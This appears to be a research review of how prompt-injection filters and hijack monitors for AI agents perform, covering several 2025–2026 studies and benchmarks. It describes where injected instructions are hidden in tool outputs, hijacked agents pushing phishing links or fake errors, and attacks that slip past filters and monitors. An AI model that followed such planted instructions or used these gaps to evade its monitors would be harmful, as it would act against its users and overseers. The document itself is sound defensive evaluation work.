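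A tester can estimate how much familiarity with public prompts raises a filter's score by running the filter on both an old public set and a small fresh one. Suppose it catches 95% of the old attacks and 80% of the new ones. Part of the drop may come from harder prompts, so the tester also runs an older filter, trained before either set existed, on both sets. If that filter falls from 70% to 62%, difficulty probably accounts for about 8 of the first filter's 15 points, and the other 7 are a rough estimate of the effect of familiarity.

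## Benchmark scores and behaviour inside agents (2026)

Developers often choose a filter for an agent by its score on a public benchmark. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai published *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, which compared ten versions of seven injection filters. The attacks were emails and tables from BIPIA, the collection of indirect injections that Biswas also used. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Sentinel had a slightly higher F1 on the emails but caught only 2% of the attacks in tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective against these attacks, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* credited PIGuard's developers with first place.

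PIGuard is the new name for InjecGuard, the classifier Li and Liu trained in 2024. Its model page, *PIGuard*, attributes the change to licensing issues.

Mozilla.ai's BIPIA data contained only attacks, so the team added 11,248 benign prompts from WildGuardMix. These are neither emails nor tables, so a filter could score well just by recognising the type of text. In the table test, attacks outnumbered benign prompts two to one, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of 0.80. PIGuard scored 0.91, and its precision implies that it flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts.

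In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), Zhuowen Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (not the Liu who co-authored InjecGuard) tested whether benchmark scores predict what a filter does inside an agent. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026. Liu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The code is public, but nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication yet.

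### Replaying tool calls without a model

An agent carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox or look up a payment, and each tool returns text. In Liu's setting, the filter checks every tool output before the model reads it.

Liu used two agent benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messages, and tau-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted an attack in the simulated data, so every output was benign and needed no labelling. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 tau-bench tasks.

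To get injected outputs, Liu put an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from its clean version and benign if it was identical. For example, a calendar search might return an event with an attack in its description, while the message confirming a new password would be unchanged.

Liu had first tried searching each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long texts when it formats an output. The search therefore missed every copy of one common attack and labelled those outputs benign, so a filter that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

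tau-bench has no places for attacks, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to the names of products, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs. Liu acknowledges that a different hiding place, such as product reviews, could favour different filters.

Liu also ran the filters on BIPIA for comparison. Unlike Mozilla.ai, Liu used benign texts of the same kinds as the attacked ones: emails, tables and answers about code.

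### Fifteen filters and two judges

Liu started with the most downloaded injection filters on Hugging Face and added several that developers had released for agents in 2026. The Deepset and Fmops filters flagged every sample from software README files, so Liu left them out. Liu also used two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as judges and gave them the user's request, which the filters did not receive.

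All figures in the table are percentages. The columns for flagged outputs and stopped tasks use each filter's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the filter flags any of its benign outputs. The catch rates use a threshold that flags 1% of the benign texts in the same test, because attacks are rare in real traffic.

| Filter | AgentDojo: benign outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | AgentDojo: attacks caught | tau-bench: benign outputs flagged | tau-bench: attacks caught | BIPIA: attacks caught |
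|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| TestSavant | 3.2 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 1.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
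| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 23.4 | 93.1 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 0.5 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 31.9 | 53.6 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 11.0 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
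| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 57.4 | 4.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama judge | – | – | 55.3 | 5.4 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other filter, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where it came thirteenth out of fifteen.

To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of filters and checks whether the two benchmarks put them in the same order. With $n$ filters, $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

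$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 105 pairs that can be formed from the fifteen filters, BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so tau is 1/105, or about 0.01. Leaving out PIGuard raises tau only to 0.12, so PIGuard alone does not explain the poor agreement.

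Kendall's tau was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.31 between BIPIA and tau-bench. None of the three values is statistically significant. With 15 filters, unrelated rankings can easily give a tau anywhere from -0.38 to 0.38, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship or show which benchmarks agree best. Several of the filters are also versions of one another. The large reversals are more convincing. Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and 15.2% in tau-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%.

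PIGuard's 2.1% depends heavily on the threshold. At its default setting, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs in the same test. One benign output, a tool's message that a password had been updated, scored 1.00. When benign outputs score this high, a threshold that lets 99% of them through also misses nearly all the attacks.

The threshold depends on very few outputs. The AgentDojo test has 585 benign outputs from three rounds, each with a different attack template. Since an output counts as benign only if it is identical to its clean version, these are almost certainly the same 195 outputs counted three times. One per cent of 195 is about two, so a single benign output with an unusual score can change the catch rate a lot. Liu attributes the Llama judge's wide 95% interval, from 26.6% to 75.2%, to a few such outputs. PIGuard's interval is much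 narrower, from 0.0% to 4.4%, and it still caught only 7.9% with five other attack templates.

Liu chose each threshold using the same benign texts as the test, which favours the filters. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to a filter will get more attacks past it, so the catch rates are upper bounds.

### How false alarms stop tasks

A filter inside an agent gets several chances to make a mistake in each task. If it flags a benign output with probability $f$, and a task has $k$ outputs, the probability that it flags at least one is

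$$1 - (1-f)^k,$$

assuming independent errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter would stop about 9.6% of tasks with ten outputs. To stop only 1% of these tasks, it could flag no more than about one benign output in 1,000.

Some filters would stop most AgentDojo tasks, even though the tasks have only 3.5 outputs on average. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the benign outputs and would stop 69.1% of the tasks, close to the 71% that the formula gives for a task of average length. PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs but would stop only 59.8% of the tasks, partly because its false alarms more often occurred in the same task.

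These figures assume that any flagged output makes the user's task fail. Some products drop the flagged output and let the agent continue, so the task may still succeed if the agent didn't need that output. A confirmation message is probably easier to do without than the list of transactions the user asked for. For such products, the share of failed tasks could be well below the share that Liu counts as stopped.

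Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, but by the rule of three its true flag rate could be as high as 0.9%. At that rate it would stop more than 8% of tasks with ten outputs. The tau-bench result is more reassuring for the filters that flagged nothing, since zero flags out of 1,533 puts the likely upper limit at about 0.2%.

Filters that flagged many benign outputs in AgentDojo generally did so in tau-bench too (Kendall's tau = 0.67, p = 0.001), but the rates were much less stable than the rankings. From AgentDojo to tau-bench, the rate rose from 30.1% to 66.9% for ProtectAI v2 and from 6.5% to 46.2% for Prismor, but fell from 31.9% to 4.8% for the first version of Prompt Guard. An operator can use one agent benchmark to rule out filters that flag far too much, but still has to measure the rate on the application's own tool outputs.

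Tests on ordinary text can't replace tests on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. PIGuard's developers had trained it to block fewer benign prompts like those in NotInject, but it still flagged nearly 30% of AgentDojo's benign outputs, which contained no instructions.

Some false positives come from how the text is formatted or labelled. AgentDojo returns records in YAML, a format that puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, the share of benign outputs that PIGuard flagged fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its catch rate at the default threshold hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling tau-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Neither change is difficult for a developer. However, even without the field names, PIGuard caught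 only 3.0% of the AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

### What PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had trained on

To explain the reversals, Liu searched the training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two filters whose developers had published enough of it to search, for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each benign BIPIA document. The search ignored differences in spacing and capital letters.

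PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails, tables and code answers with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. In PIGuard's data, Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. The data also contained about 31% of BIPIA's benign emails.

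Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half, so PIGuard had not trained on any of the attack strings it caught. It caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves and 95.1% from the test half alone. But the two halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of document, so the test did not hold out a whole source as Fomin's did. Mozilla.ai had nevertheless described its BIPIA test as outside the filters' training distribution. Li and Liu had also used BIPIA attacks in their comparison, so the audit casts some doubt on InjecGuard's catch rate there too.

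As recently as September 2026, *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* called BIPIA an independent evaluation dataset. Whether it is independent depends on each filter's training data.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only in short prompts. Liu could therefore compare familiar and unfamiliar attacks when both were surrounded by tau-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with the other nine attacks, so having seen the attack strings apparently didn't help.

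By contrast, Liu found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions in the five Horizon-Labs training sources that contained injections in documents or tool outputs. Horizon-Labs still had the highest catch rate on both agent benchmarks. Its training data resembled those benchmarks in form, with instructions planted in structured tool output.

### Form of the input or shared attack strings

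Liu concludes that a filter's success depends mostly on whether inputs resemble its training data in form, and much less on whether the training data contains the same attack strings as the test. PIGuard's results fit this well, since it caught nearly all the unfamiliar attacks in BIPIA's familiar documents but only about half of the familiar attacks in unfamiliar product names.

The comparison of 52.1% with 55.8% rules out a very large benefit from having seen the attack strings, but not a moderate one. The percentages imply roughly 490 outputs with familiar attacks and 95 with unfamiliar ones. If these outputs were independent, the results would be compatible with familiarity raising the catch rate by up to about 7 points or lowering it by up to about 15. The true range must be wider because the 95 outputs came from only nine attacks, and those nine may have been easier to catch.

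Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard, and it processes up to 2,048 tokens. PIGuard processes only 512, so it would miss an attack further into a long output. This limit can't explain most of PIGuard's result on AgentDojo, since it flagged 73.1% of the injected outputs at the default threshold. But with these other differences between the models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form of the training data.

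Several filters don't fully fit the conclusion. Prismor was trained on ordinary prompts, yet it caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Liu attributes this to AgentDojo's templates, which address the model openly, much like a direct injection. That is plausible, but it means that an attack's wording matters as well as the form of the surrounding text. Sheltron was trained on agent-style inputs but caught only 20.1% of the same attacks. Prompt Guard 2's model card doesn't mention agent data, but both sizes of the model caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark and flagged almost no benign outputs.

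The audit can't settle these cases because it covers only two of the 15 filters and detects only verbatim copies. For PIGuard, the copies it found are enough to show that BIPIA was not a test on unfamiliar data. Liu trained no filters, but a direct test of the conclusion would involve training one copy of a filter on attack strings as short prompts and another copy on the same strings inside tool outputs.

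The BIPIA results for different attack goals give some further support. The goal of some BIPIA attacks is to get the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other filter or judge caught more than 20%.

The judges had the user's request, so they could have detected that the user hadn't asked for the extra task. They mostly didn't, perhaps because their instructions, the only set Liu tried, focused on unrequested actions. The Qwen judge caught more than 60% of the attacks on code but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question. On AgentDojo, the Llama judge can't have relied on memorised attacks, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark appeared.

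### Monitors that read a whole session

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar failure in a different kind of tool. The monitors in this study examine the record of a finished session to determine whether an attacker took control of the agent. They don't screen text before the model reads it, so the study doesn't replicate Liu's.

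Abbasi and colleagues trained five monitors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and ran them on recorded AgentDojo sessions. The monitors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions did contain usable information.

The highest of those scores came from a classifier that counts words and word pairs. Five fixed attack strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the benign ones, and a rule that looked only for these strings would have had an AUC of 0.998. A filter that had learned the strings could therefore do very well on AgentDojo even if it couldn't recognise other attacks. Liu found no AgentDojo templates in the data of the two audited filters. Wolf Defender, which came second, has not made its training data public,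 and its model card reports results on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on AgentDojo without training on either collection. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.930, though Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, which may have helped. It flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the benign ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

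### PIArena and tests of the whole system

Liu's replay tests the filter without the model. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing the two together. A tester chooses a set of tasks, an attack, a defence and a model, and the platform measures the attack success rate and utility, meaning how well the model does the user's task. If a filter flags a document, the user gets a fixed refusal, so false alarms reduce utility.

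Geng and colleagues used 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. The attacks were meant to make the model give the user phishing links, advertisements, false claims about an expired subscription or fake system errors. The table gives averages in percent for Qwen3-4B, a small, freely available model, with four filters at their default settings. A plain attack contains only the attacker's request, while a combined one adds several common injection techniques.

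| Filter | Utility without attacks | Plain attacks that succeeded | Combined attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 56 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 27 | 22 |
| Prompt Guard | 66 | 30 | 25 |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 26 | 12 |
| AttentionTracker | 15 | 0 | 0 |

AttentionTracker stopped every attack but left the application almost useless. PIGuard reduced utility only slightly and prevented about half of the plain attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It cut their success rate from 86% to 15% on one set of short passages, but only from 85% to 80% on long government reports. The 512-token limit may be part of the reason.

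Attacks that planted false information for the model to repeat succeeded 81% of the time with or without the PIGuard filter. The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions may find nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *WAInjectBench* that filters for web agents mostly fail on attacks without explicit instructions.

Geng and colleagues also tested the filters on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 15%, whereas its catch rate in Liu's study was 2.1%. The results differ mainly because of the threshold. Geng and colleagues used the default, and Liu found that PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks at that setting. At the default, it would also stop 59.8% of tasks with no attacker present. These false alarms may account for some of the drop in attack success,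 because an agent that stops at a harmless output never reaches the attack.

An agent can keep high utility on these benchmarks while few attacks succeed. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report that a simple defence between the agent and its tools achieved an attack success rate of zero, or the lowest possible, on AgentDojo, tau-bench and two other benchmarks, while the agent still completed most of its tasks. Because a few strings are enough to identify AgentDojo's attacks, such a result needs to be confirmed on attacks with more varied wording. PIArena's agent results include no utility figures for filters, so they can't show whether any of the four filters performs nearly as well.
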